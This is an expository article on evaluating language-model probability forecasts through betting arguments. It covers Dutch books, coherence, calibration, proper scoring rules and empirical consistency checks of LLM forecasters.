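# Judging AI forecasters by whether bettors with limited means can profit from their forecasts

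## Forecasts as betting prices

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event whose outcome nobody knows yet, such as 0.70 for rain tomorrow or 0.05 for a recession by June. Weather services and economists routinely publish these forecasts. People now also ask language models, the programs behind chat assistants, for them, often when making a personal decision. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives major life events, natural disasters and economic outcomes as typical subjects.

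A single outcome provides little evidence of whether a probability forecast was good. If a model gives rain a probability of 0.70 and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been right, since it gave a dry day 0.30. One old approach treats the probability as a price. Anyone who doubts the forecast may bet against it at that price, and the forecaster loses credit if these bettors make money. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti built theories of rational belief on such bets in the 1920s and 1930s, and in 1939 the French mathematician Jean Ville worked out what follows when the bettor has a limited budget. The harder question is how much trust a language model's forecasts deserve merely because nobody can profit by betting against them.

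### What a price of 70 cents offers

A forecast can be read as a betting price. Under this reading, a forecaster who gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.70 offers to trade with anyone, buying or selling at 70 cents a contract that pays 1 dollar if it rains and nothing otherwise. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the same convention for mathematical statements, so a probability of 50% means that shares in the statement trade at 50 cents.

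A buyer pays 70 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains, gaining 30 cents if it rains and losing 70 if it does not. The seller takes the other side, losing 30 cents if it rains and gaining 70 if it does not. In general, a stake b on an event priced p gains b(1 − p) if the event happens and loses bp if it does not, where a negative b means a sale.

Commercial bookmakers protect themselves by selling bets at a higher price than they buy them. A single stated probability has no such gap, so a bettor can profit from an error in either direction. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.70 chance of rain on each of 100 days, and bettors can buy or sell a contract for 70 cents that pays 1 dollar if it rains. If it rains on 80 of those days, a bettor who buys one contract each day pays 70 dollars and receives 80. If it rains on only 60, a bettor who sells one each day makes 10 dollars. If it rains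 on 70, both break even. Bettors have to choose a side beforehand, so only those who can tell whether a price is too high or too low can exploit the error.

*A Betting Interpretation for Probabilities and Dempster-Shafer Degrees of Belief* (Shafer, 2010) distinguishes three ways of reading a probability as a price. The classical reading takes it as the correct price, and the subjective reading takes it as the price some individual would pay. The third, which Shafer credits to Ville, is a prediction that no strategy for exploiting the prices will multiply the money it risks by a large factor. This third reading best suits a language model, which never offered any bets, because it requires no view on what the model believes or would agree to.

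The money is usually hypothetical. Andrews and Sarkar collected answers that nobody can trade against, and they use the computed profits to measure how inconsistent those answers are. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) also allows play money, as well as stakes so small that the bettor does not care about losing them. Its one firm condition is that the bettor declares the bet before the outcome is known.

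### The game, round by round

In this game the language model is the bookmaker and the person testing it is the bettor, as in *Axioms for validity* (2026). Philosophers often swap these terms. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the "bookie" exploits someone else's prices. Other writers call the bettor Skeptic, trader or arbitrageur.

The bettor starts with a capital of 1. Each round of the game in Shafer then runs as follows:

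1. The forecaster states a price p for some event.
2. The bettor sees the price and chooses a stake b.
3. The outcome y arrives: 1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not.
4. The bettor's capital changes by b(y − p).

The running total is the bettor's capital process. One rule limits the stakes: the bettor may never place a bet that could push the capital below zero. With capital K, this means buying at most K/p contracts or selling at most K/(1 − p). At a price of 0.70, a bettor with 1 dollar can buy about 1.43 contracts or sell about 3.33. Three rounds might go like this:

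| Round | Price | Bettor's move | Event | Capital afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | buys 0.5 contracts | happens | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.40 | sells 1 contract | does not happen | 1.55 |
| 3 | 0.90 | sells 2 contracts | happens | 1.35 |

*Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (Shafer, 2023) adds rules for honest betting. The bettor may not borrow to keep going. Only the final capital counts, so the bettor in the table can claim 1.35 but not the 1.55. A bettor who runs several tests against the same forecaster must report the total over all of them, including the losing ones.

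The forecaster has more freedom. It does not need a plan for what to forecast next or an overall theory connecting the questions, and its prices can come from a neural network or a statistical model. Without this freedom, the game would be of little use for judging language models, because they answer whatever their users ask.

### Three meanings of "no bettor can profit"

Some bettor will always have won something, if only by luck, so the claim that nobody can profit has to be stated more precisely. The literature contains three quite different versions of it.

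**No Dutch book.** A Dutch book is a set of bets at the forecaster's prices that makes money in every possible outcome. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, give a minimal example in which exactly one of two events must happen and the forecaster prices them at $0.60 and $0.50. A bettor sells the forecaster both contracts, collects $1.10 and later pays out exactly $1. The 10-cent profit is certain, so this test needs only questions with known logical connections, not their outcomes. By de Finetti's theorem, prices allow no Dutch book exactly when they are coherent, meaning that they fit at least one probability distribution over the possible outcomes.

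**No large growth of a limited budget.** Here the bettor plays the game above over many questions and cannot be sure of winning any of them. The forecaster passes if the bettor's capital never becomes large. Shafer (2006), in *The Game-Theoretic Framework for Probability*, states the principle that a bettor will not get rich without risking bankruptcy. What counts as large is a matter of judgement. *The Language of Betting* suggests that multiplying the money by 5 might merit attention, while a factor of 100 or 1000 might count as conclusive. A bettor can still get lucky, but a theorem of Ville's shows that if the forecasts are right, the chance of multiplying the budget by 100 is at most 1 in 100.

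**No unbounded gain.** The third form concerns an endless sequence of prices and specifies the bettors in advance. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) uses all the trading strategies that a computer can carry out in polynomial time, roughly those whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of days. A trader beats the forecaster if the possible value of its holdings rises without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The paper calls a forecaster that no such trader beats a logical inductor. No finite record can show whether a forecaster meets this standard, so nobody can check it by collecting a language model's answers. The standard applies instead to algorithms about which one can prove theorems.

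A coin example shows how much the first two forms differ. Suppose a forecaster prices heads and tails at 0.50 each on every toss, but the coin lands heads three-quarters of the time. The prices add up to 1, and no combination of bets on a toss makes money whichever way the coin lands, so there is no Dutch book. Now suppose a bettor puts half of the current capital on heads each time, as in an example from *Hedging in Sequential Experiments* (2024). Heads multiplies the capital by 1.5 and tails halves it. Starting with 1 dollar, the bettor has about 13.70 after 20 tosses with 15 heads, and roughly 480,000 after 100 tosses with 75 heads. The same strategy would do badly with a fair coin, since 10 heads in 20 tosses would leave less than 6 cents.

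A forecaster can't keep giving inconsistent probabilities without letting bettors profit. If it repeatedly assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two mutually exclusive events, a bettor can sell a $1 bet on each for a total of $1.10 and owe at most $1, making at least 10 cents without risk each time. Repeating this often enough multiplies any starting budget.

### Calibration, the Brier score and the log score

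Most published evaluations of forecasters do not mention bets. They report calibration and one or two scores.

A forecaster is calibrated if events given probability p happen about a fraction p of the time:

- Ten forecasts of 0.70, and 7 of the events happen: calibrated.
- Ten forecasts of 0.70, and 4 of the events happen: too high.

In the second case, a bettor who sold one contract on each question collected 7 dollars and paid out 4. Poor calibration is therefore one of the simplest flaws to bet against, if the bettor suspects it in time.

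The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, (p − y)², averaged over questions. Lower is better:

- Forecast 0.70, event happens: (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09.
- Forecast 0.70, event does not happen: (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Higher, meaning closer to zero, is better:

- Forecast 0.70, event happens: ln 0.70 ≈ −0.36.
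- Forecast 0.70, event does not happen: ln 0.30 ≈ −1.20.

Sign conventions vary, so published numbers are easy to misread. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports the Brier score as above when evaluating models but flips its sign when using it as a training reward. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) also makes higher scores better, and it adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so the first Brier example scores −0.18.

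Both scores are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. If that belief is 0.70, reporting 0.70 gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, and reporting either 0.50 or 0.90 gives 0.25. The expected log score is −0.61 for reporting 0.70 and −0.76 for reporting 0.90. The two rules differ most in how they penalize confident errors. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, the Brier penalty can never exceed 1, while the log penalty has no limit. A forecast of 0.99 for an event that does not happen receives a Brier penalty of 0.98 and a log penalty of 4.6.

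Calibration alone is a weak standard, since a forecaster who always states the long-run average can meet it. Suppose it rains on 5 days out of 10. One forecaster says 0.50 every day, is perfectly calibrated, and has a Brier score of 0.25. Another says 0.90 on the five wet days and 0.10 on the five dry ones. The second is slightly miscalibrated, because its 0.90 should have been 1 and its 0.10 should have been 0, yet its Brier score is 0.01. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) splits the Brier score into a calibration term and a refinement term, which measures how much outcomes vary among the occasions that received the same forecast. The constant forecast's entire score of 0.25 comes from the refinement term. A bettor who can see whether it is raining can profit from that forecast, but one with no information about the weather cannot.

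### Getting a probability out of a language model

A human bookmaker posts one price for everyone, but a language model produces a new answer each time somebody asks, so the experimenter has to decide which answer counts as the price. Most studies have the model write out a number. Filbry and colleagues mention the alternative of reading the probability off the weights that the model assigns to possible next words.

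The simplest procedure is to ask the model one question per session. Andrews and Sarkar used this as their baseline. Each query was about a single event, such as a stock's next-day return falling in a certain range, and the model could not see its other answers. They chose this format because it resembles ordinary use, where different people ask different things in separate conversations.

Experimenters can also ask related questions together, which made the answers much more consistent in two studies. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, about all 14 next-day events in a single query, the inconsistencies between its answers almost vanished. Filbry and colleagues found a similar effect with questions about politics, technology and other public events. Across separate chats, the answers broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios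 for nearly every combination of model and rule. Within one dialogue, the share fell to 10% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and to one scenario out of 30 for Gemma-4-31B. They explain that the models have learned the rules but don't keep the same picture of the world from one chat to the next. If so, consistent answers to grouped questions are weak evidence that users asking in separate chats will get consistent answers.

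A third procedure asks the same question several times and averages the answers. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so identical prompts can yield different numbers. In practice this noise can be small. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five passes 95% of the time, and averaging made its forecasts only modestly more consistent. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) had a model make 6,075 survey forecasts three times each, and about 96% of the variance was between cases rather than between repeats of the same case.

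Wording seems to matter more. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), four models answered questions in seven equivalent phrasings. In 11 of 12 settings, rephrasing a question changed whether the answer was correct more often than repeating it in the same words did. For one small model, Qwen-3 8B, the rates on a test of common misconceptions were 17.2% with rephrasing and 6.6% with repetition. Those questions had right and wrong answers, so the result applies to probabilities only by analogy. Andrews and Sarkar have more direct evidence. Mentioning that the user's phone battery was at 70% made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts significantly less consistent with one another.

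Even the answer format can change a price. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) compares prompts for one probability with prompts for five weighted estimates of it, and some of its prompts allow only multiples of one seventh as answers. A forecast of 70% would have to be rounded to 71.43%, and in the worst case rounding shifts a price by about 7 cents.

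These differences affect which trades a bettor can make. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.66 for one phrasing of a question and 0.74 for another. If both count as its prices, a bettor can buy at 66 cents, sell at 74, and keep 8 cents whatever happens. If the experimenter fixes one phrasing in advance, or posts the average of 0.70, that profit disappears even though the model hasn't changed.

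## Dutch books and coherence

A model that prices one question at both 0.66 and 0.74 is obviously inconsistent. Other inconsistencies involve several questions and may not be apparent from any two of the answers. De Finetti's theorem, that prices on any finite list of events allow no Dutch book exactly when they are coherent, covers both kinds.

### De Finetti's theorem

A forecaster might be asked three yes-or-no questions about a share's return on the next trading day: will it fall in a certain lower range, will it fall in the adjoining upper range, and will it fall in either of the two? With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the only possible outcomes are (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0). A forecast is also a list of three numbers, such as (0.4, 0.3, 0.7).

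A forecast is coherent if it is a weighted average of the possible outcomes, where the weights are probabilities, so they are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose the possible outcomes are (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0). The forecast (0.4, 0.3, 0.7) is coherent because it is the average of these outcomes with weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. In every outcome the last number is the sum of the other two, so the same is true of every weighted average, and the forecast (0.4, 0.3, 0.8) is therefore incoherent.

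Write p for the list of prices, v for an outcome and b for the bettor's list of stakes. The bettor's profit in outcome v is the sum of bᵢ(vᵢ − pᵢ) over all questions i. The proof that coherent prices allow no Dutch book is short:

1. Suppose p is an average of the outcomes with certain weights.
2. Average the bettor's profit over the outcomes with the same weights. Since the outcomes average to p, the profits average to 0, whatever the stakes.
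3. Positive numbers cannot average to 0, so the bettor fails to profit in at least one outcome.

The other direction, that incoherent prices always allow a Dutch book, takes some geometry:

1. The coherent forecasts form a solid shape with the outcomes as its corners (a triangle in the example above). An incoherent p lies outside it.
2. Let q be the point of the shape nearest to p, and let the bettor stake bᵢ = qᵢ − pᵢ. This means buying wherever p is below q and selling wherever it is above.
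3. For every outcome v, the sum of bᵢ(vᵢ − qᵢ) is at least 0. If it were negative, a small step from q towards v would stay inside the shape and come closer to p, so q would not be the nearest point.
4. The profit in outcome v is that sum plus the sum of bᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ), which is the squared distance from p to q. The bettor therefore earns at least the squared distance in every outcome.

For the two events priced at 0.60 and 0.50, exactly one of which must happen, the nearest coherent forecast is (0.55, 0.45). A bettor following the recipe sells 0.05 contracts on each event and earns half a cent whichever event happens.

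According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ramsey mentioned the sure loss from a Dutch book only in passing, and Lehman and Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that coherent prices prevent such a loss. This guarantee covers a finite number of bets on outcomes that are really possible. A tester who overlooks a logical link between two questions will count impossible outcomes as possible and may miss a Dutch book.

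### The best Dutch book per unit of stake

Doubling every stake in a Dutch book doubles the profit, so the size of the profit means little unless the stakes are limited. Andrews and Sarkar cap the total stake at 1, counting both purchases and sales, and *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) proposes the same cap. A stake is a contract's payout, so a contract bought at 5 cents counts as much toward the cap as one with the same payout bought at 95 cents.

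Finding the best Dutch book is then a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly:

- Choose stakes bᵢ and a number t, making t as large as possible.
- In every possible outcome v, the sum of bᵢ(vᵢ − pᵢ) must be at least t.
- The sum of the absolute stakes |bᵢ| must be at most 1.

The largest t is the arbitrage profit, and it is 0 exactly when the prices are coherent. The programme needs one constraint per outcome, which is a problem when many loosely related events produce a huge number of outcomes.

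The arbitrage profit also equals the smallest d for which the forecast can be made coherent without changing any price by more than d. Andrews and Sarkar prove this by treating the problem as a game. The bettor chooses stakes bᵢ, an opponent chooses a coherent forecast q, and the bettor receives the sum of bᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ). Letting the opponent choose any coherent q, instead of a single outcome, doesn't hurt the bettor, because an average of profits is never below the worst of them. By the minimax theorem, it makes no difference who moves first. If the opponent moves first, the bettor will put the whole stake on the question where q and p differ most, and earn that difference. The opponent therefore picks the q whose largest difference from p is as small as possible.

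*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a version of the proof in a few lines and traces the result to work since 2002 on measuring incoherence.

Andrews and Sarkar illustrate the calculation with an especially incoherent set of answers about one share. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the next day's return would lie between minus one standard deviation and zero, and 0.3833 that it would lie between zero and plus one. It gave 0.8167 for the two ranges together, although the parts add up to only 0.7833. A bettor buys a third of a contract on each part, for 26.11 cents in all, and sells a third of a contract on the whole for 27.22 cents. The payouts cancel if the return lands in either range, and no contract pays out if it lands outside both, so the bettor keeps about 1.11 cents in every case, or 0.0111 per unit of stake. Raising the price of each part by 0.0111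 and cutting the price of the whole by the same amount would make the three coherent.

The contradiction is 3.34 cents, three times the arbitrage profit, because the cap forces the bettor to spread the stake over three contracts. If the same gap had separated two wordings of a single question, the profit would have been 1.67 cents. For a gap of a given size, this measure is therefore lower when the contradiction involves more prices, which matters when comparing results from different sets of questions.

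Adding questions can never lower the arbitrage profit, because the bettor is free to ignore them. Rounding to four decimal places changes each price by at most 0.00005, so it cannot create a larger profit than that. The programme also detects every kind of incoherence in the answers it receives, so an arbitrage profit of 0 means that those answers are coherent. Filbry and colleagues search for only three patterns: different prices for two descriptions of one event, a higher price for an event than for a broader one that contains it, and prices for an event and its complement that do not add up to 1. Answers could pass all three checks and still be incoherent, for example if the prices for two separate ranges do not add up to the price for the combined range. Coherent forecasts can still be absurd. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that all share prices will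 rise by exactly 150%.

### A market maker that moves its prices

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) limits the bettor in another way. It treats the forecaster as a logarithmic market maker, a trader that raises its price as people buy and lowers it as they sell. A bettor who moves the price of an event from p to p′ earns log p′ − log p if the event happens and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it does not, where log is the natural logarithm. The paper's measure is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee by moving the prices. It needs no cap on stakes, because each trade makes the next one less attractive.

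For an event priced at a and its negation priced at c, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 log( √(a(1 − c)) + √((1 − a)c) ).

A bettor who moves the two prices to p and 1 − p earns a total of log[p² / (a(1 − c))] if the event happens and log[(1 − p)² / ((1 − a)c)] if it does not. Raising p increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is highest when they are equal. Solving for p and substituting it back gives the formula. With prices of 0.5 and 0.6, the bettor moves them to about 0.45 and 0.55 and earns 0.0102 either way. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the guaranteed profit is at least 0.01, which corresponds to giving the Republican and Democratic parties a combined 110% chance of winning a presidential election.

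The two measures can disagree sharply:

| Price of event | Price of negation | Arbitrage profit (stake capped at 1) | Logarithmic measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.057 |

The prices 0.50 and 0.60 add up to 10 cents too much, and 0.89 and 0.01 to 10 cents too little. A bettor with a capped stake earns the same from either pair. Against a market maker that moves its prices, profit depends on how many contracts the bettor can trade before the margin disappears. Each contract shifts the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), by the same amount, and near 0 or 1 such a shift barely changes the price. Moving a price from 0.50 to 0.45 takes 0.20 contracts, and moving one from 0.89 to 0.97 takes 1.25. The bettor therefore trades about six times as much in the second case, although both start with a 10-cent margin.

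Paleka and colleagues consider it counterintuitive to treat these pairs alike, and their objection is reasonable for rare events. A price of 0.89 for no flood implies 0.11 for a flood, eleven times the stated 0.01, and anyone setting an insurance premium would care about that factor. Someone making bets of a fixed size would care about the 10-cent difference instead. The logarithmic measure also gives far less weight to small errors in the middle of the scale. Shrinking the gap there from 10 cents to 1 cuts the measure by a factor of about 100, compared with 10 for the arbitrage profit. That suits forecasters whose answers vary slightly from run to run, but a few extreme prices can dominate an average over many questions.

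### Conditional bets

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as a power cut if a storm reaches the coast. The matching contract pays 1 dollar if both happen and nothing if the storm arrives without a power cut. If the storm doesn't reach the coast, the bet is cancelled and the buyer gets the price back. Coherence requires the price of a contract on the storm, multiplied by the price of the conditional contract, to equal the price of a contract on both events.

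Suppose a model says 0.50 for the storm, 0.60 for a power cut given the storm, and 0.20 for both. The last number should have been 0.30, and a bettor can collect the difference:

1. Buy a contract on both events for 20 cents.
2. Sell a conditional contract on a power cut for 60 cents.
3. Sell 0.6 of a contract on the storm for 30 cents.

If the storm comes, the payouts on the first two contracts cancel and the bettor owes 60 cents on the third. If it doesn't, the bettor refunds 60 cents on the conditional contract. The two sales bring in 90 cents and the purchase costs 20, so after paying out the 60 cents, the bettor keeps 10 cents in either case. On the logarithmic measure, the same three prices score about 0.013, just above the threshold for failure.

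### Bets made before and after the news

The model's conditional price for a power cut given a storm is set before the storm arrives. The model will give a new price for a power cut once the storm has arrived, and de Finetti's theorem does not require the two prices to match. David Lewis found a Dutch book against forecasters whose two prices differ, and Paul Teller published it in 1973 with credit to Lewis.

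Suppose the model now assigns a probability of 0.50 to the storm and 0.60 to a power cut given the storm, but will assign only 0.40 to a power cut once the storm comes. Today a bettor sells the model a conditional contract for 60 cents. If the storm comes, the bettor buys the contract back for 40 cents and is 20 cents ahead. If it doesn't, the bettor refunds the 60 cents and breaks even. The bettor also sells the model 0.2 of a contract on the storm for 10 cents, which makes the total profit 10 cents with or without the storm. In *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, Talbott (2008) gives a similar example in which two bets before the news and one after it cost the forecaster 2 cents in every outcome.

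To use this strategy, the bettor has to know in advance which way the model's probability will move. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* points out that the strategy doesn't work against a person who picks new probabilities on the day without following a rule. Few people have such a rule, but a language model with fixed weights comes close, since a tester can put an invented news report into the prompt today and read off the new price. The prediction fails if the company replaces the model in the meantime.

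Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, turn the idea into a condition for any model that updates: its current forecast must equal the average of its future forecasts, weighted by its own probabilities for the news. Say a model puts a recession at 0.50. It thinks a strong and a weak jobs report equally likely, and would answer 0.30 after a strong one and 0.60 after a weak one. Its expected future price is 0.45, and a bettor can collect the missing 5 cents:

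1. Today, sell the model a recession contract for 50 cents.
2. Today, pay the model 45 cents for a contract that will pay out whatever its recession price is after the report.
3. After the report, use that payout to buy a recession contract from the model.

The recession contracts cancel, and the bettor keeps 5 cents. Reason and colleagues also calculate that if the model must always hold enough money to cover the contracts it has sold, the most a bettor can take for certain is a fraction D/(1 + D) of the model's starting wealth, where D is the largest gap between a current probability and its expected future value. Here D is 0.05, so the fraction is about 4.8%. This limit differs from the cap on total stake, so the percentages are not comparable with arbitrage profits.

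For a model that follows the news, the condition forbids predictable drift. Its price for an event may jump with every headline, but if its expected price for next week is 0.45, its price now should also be 0.45. This expectation is calculated from the model's own probabilities for the news, which may be wrong. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) studies the corresponding condition under real frequencies, where successive forecasts of one event, followed by the outcome itself, must show no drift on average given the forecasts so far. This is equivalent to a form of calibration. A model whose prices show no drift under its own probabilities could still fail this second condition.

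Conditional questions alone also do not show how a model will update on new information. A model might give a sensible probability for a power cut if the storm comes, but a quite different probability after a report that the storm has come. Paleka and colleagues omit a separate check for updating because their conditional checks already cover conditional probabilities, but those checks would not detect this difference.

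Bas van Fraassen drew a stronger and much more disputed principle from bets across time. His principle of Reflection requires a person's current probability for an event, conditional on their later giving it probability r, to be r. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two well-known counterexamples. In William Talbott's, someone who ate spaghetti last night knows that in a year she will have forgotten and will give a probability of about 0.1 to having eaten it, but she has no reason to doubt it now. In David Christensen's, someone has taken a drug that will soon make him believe he can fly. Both would be foolish to adopt their future opinions now, even though a bettor could exploit them for refusing. Similarly, an irrelevant remark about a phone battery can shift a language model's forecasts. A model that predicted such a shift would do better not to adjust its forecast in advance.

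### From sure loss to irrationality

The theorems describe prices. Turning them into a reason why anybody's probabilities ought to be coherent takes further premises:

1. A stated probability is a fair price, at which the forecaster should be willing to buy or sell.
2. Bets that are fair one at a time are still fair as a package.
3. Being open to a sure loss is a defect.

People turn down bets at their own odds for many reasons. The sum may be frighteningly large or, as Ramsey noticed, too small to bother with. Experiments have tested whether language models act on the probabilities they state. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains, including screening patients for kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. For the best models, the stated probability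 alone gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were less consistent, and often required a higher probability before acting when the prompt described the choice as a bet. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models accepted or refused contracts roughly in line with their own stated chances of success, but all of them were risk averse. The premise that models act on their stated probabilities is therefore a fair approximation for strong models but a poor one for weak ones. A tester who only uses the answers as prices doesn't need this premise, but the test then measures the answers and not any willingness to bet.

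The premise about packages fails in everyday cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a man with 4 dollars who needs 2 for the bus. He would happily make either of two 2-dollar bets but not both, because if he lost both he would have to walk home. The usual replies are to measure payoffs by their value to the bettor instead of in money, or to keep the stakes small. Neither fully answers the objection, because both assume that the values of separate bets add up.

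A language model's prices may also not form a single set that can fairly be tested for coherence. Dragonevskiy gives the example of a model trained on two authors, one who asserts a claim and one who denies it. If the style of a prompt points to one author with 60% reliability, the best predictor of the text will give the claim 0.60 in one style and 0.40 in the other. Each answer is correct as a prediction of what the author would write, yet a bettor can buy at 40 cents and sell at 60. Dragonevskiy replies that a user's choice of style is no evidence about the claim, so an assistant should not let it move the price. That seems right for paraphrases, but it is less clear when a user mentions feeling optimistic about a share, because the optimism might have a basis. Andrews suggests giving the model one fixed role for each batch of questions and testing only within it.

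The idea that exposure to a sure loss is a defect has attracted the most criticism. One objection is that the forecaster may never meet a clever bettor, or may decline to trade. Another comes from Alan Hájek, who points out that incoherent prices also offer a sure gain to a forecaster who gets the other side of the same bets, which he calls a Czech book. This possible gain ought to count in favour of incoherence if the possible loss counts against it. Hájek answers this objection by having the forecaster accept favourable bets as well as fair ones.

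A more common reply, which Brian Skyrms attributes to Ramsey, treats the loss as a symptom. On this view, the problem with incoherent probabilities is that the forecaster values the same thing differently depending on how it is described. In the share example, contracts on the two separate ranges together pay the same as a contract on the combined range, but the model priced the pair at 78.33 cents and the single contract at 81.67. At least one of these prices is wrong even if nobody trades. Christensen (1996) goes further and argues that coherence is a norm for beliefs themselves, and that the bets only reveal when beliefs violate it.

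The reply works less well for logical truths. Someone who doubts Fermat's last theorem, not having heard of the proof, gives a logical truth a probability below 1 and is open to a sure loss, but it is hard to find two conflicting valuations in that case, or anything unreasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that the argument can still support coherence as a kind of consistency, given substantial assumptions about how beliefs and preferences connect. The symptom reading needs weaker assumptions for language models, because a user who gets 78% from one set of questions and 82% from another has received conflicting advice, whatever the model believes or prefers.

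### A better score in every outcome

Another argument for coherence uses scoring rules instead of bets. De Finetti showed that for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast has a better Brier score in every possible outcome. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) extended this to every continuous proper score that adds up over questions. They also proved the converse, that no other forecast scores at least as well as a given coherent forecast in every outcome.

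In an example from Predd and colleagues, event E cannot happen without event F, so a forecast of 0.95 for E and 0.55 for F is incoherent. The table compares its total Brier penalty, where lower is better, with those of two coherent forecasts. Predd and colleagues use 0.60 for E and 0.90 for F. The other forecast, 0.75 for both, is the coherent one nearest to the original.

| Outcome | 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.60 and 0.90 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
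|---|---|---|---|
| Both happen | 0.205 | 0.170 | 0.125 |
| Only F happens | 1.105 | 0.370 | 0.625 |
| Neither happens | 1.205 | 1.170 | 1.125 |

For the Brier score, the proof reuses the nearest point q from de Finetti's theorem. The total penalty of a forecast p is its squared distance from the outcome v. This equals the squared distance from v to q, plus the squared distance from q to p, plus twice the sum of bᵢ(vᵢ − qᵢ). The last sum is never negative, so moving from p to q improves the score by at least the squared distance between them. Here each price moves by 0.20, which guarantees an improvement of 0.08. Dragonevskiy observes that the same argument shows that enforcing only some of the logical constraints, by moving to the nearest forecast that satisfies them, also improves the Brier score in every outcome.

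Other scores need a more general notion of distance, and the dominating forecast may differ between scores. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, notes that later work removed the requirement that a forecast's total score be the sum of its scores on individual questions. He then replaces continuity with a weaker condition and proves that no weaker condition is sufficient.

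The guaranteed improvement shrinks with the square of the correction, so it is tiny for mild incoherence. In the share example, moving all three prices by 0.0111 improves the total Brier score by at least 0.0004, while a single forecast of 0.40 incurs a penalty of 0.16 or 0.36, depending on the outcome. A coherent forecast can also score worse than an incoherent one. For example, giving both E and F a probability of 0 is coherent, but if both happen the penalty is 2, almost ten times that of the incoherent forecast in the table.

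## How much guaranteed profit language models allow

Because searching for Dutch books doesn't require knowing outcomes, researchers have been able to test several dozen language models. Most of these models' forecasts allow some guaranteed profit, but the amount varies greatly between models and depends on how the tester asks for the forecasts.

### Ten checks on questions from the news

Paleka and colleagues ran the first large study, in December 2024. They collected 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and used a language model to write 1,000 more from news articles. All the questions had known answers by late August 2024. GPT-4o then wrote logically related questions, for example by negating a question or joining two into "A and B" and "A or B". They used further model calls to discard combinations that made little sense or had the wrong logic.

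Most forecasters in the study answered 5,000 such groups, 500 for each of ten checks, with every question asked separately. A group fails when the guaranteed profit on the logarithmic measure reaches 0.01. The table gives the failure rates of o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models. The last two columns give the correlation, across all the forecasters, between violation size and Brier score. A positive correlation means more coherent forecasters were also more accurate. In each pair of columns, the first covers questions from forecasting sites and the second covers questions from news articles.

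| Check | What coherence requires | Failures, sites | Failures, news | Correlation, sites | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A and not-A add up to 1 | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | two wordings get one price | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | if A implies B, A is not priced above B | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | A plus B equals "A or B" plus "A and B" | 65% | 57% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
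| And | "A and B" lies within the limits set by A and B | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | "A or B" lies within the limits set by A and B | 48% | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" | 60% | 63% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | A times "B given A" equals "A and B" | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | the same with three events | 30% | 54% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | A equals the average of "A given B" and "A given not-B", weighted by the price of B | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

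The models in this study are long superseded, so their failure rates are mainly of historical interest. The correlations with the Brier score matter more, because they bear on whether a test that doesn't need outcomes can stand in for a measure of accuracy. Over all ten checks, they were 0.62 for the site questions and 0.49 for the news questions. These are only slightly higher than the correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 between the Brier score and the models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. A second measure had higher correlations, 0.85 and 0.66. It compares the violations with the random error of a forecaster that simulates the world many times and counts how often each event occurs. But the sample of forecasters was small, and Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that some of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

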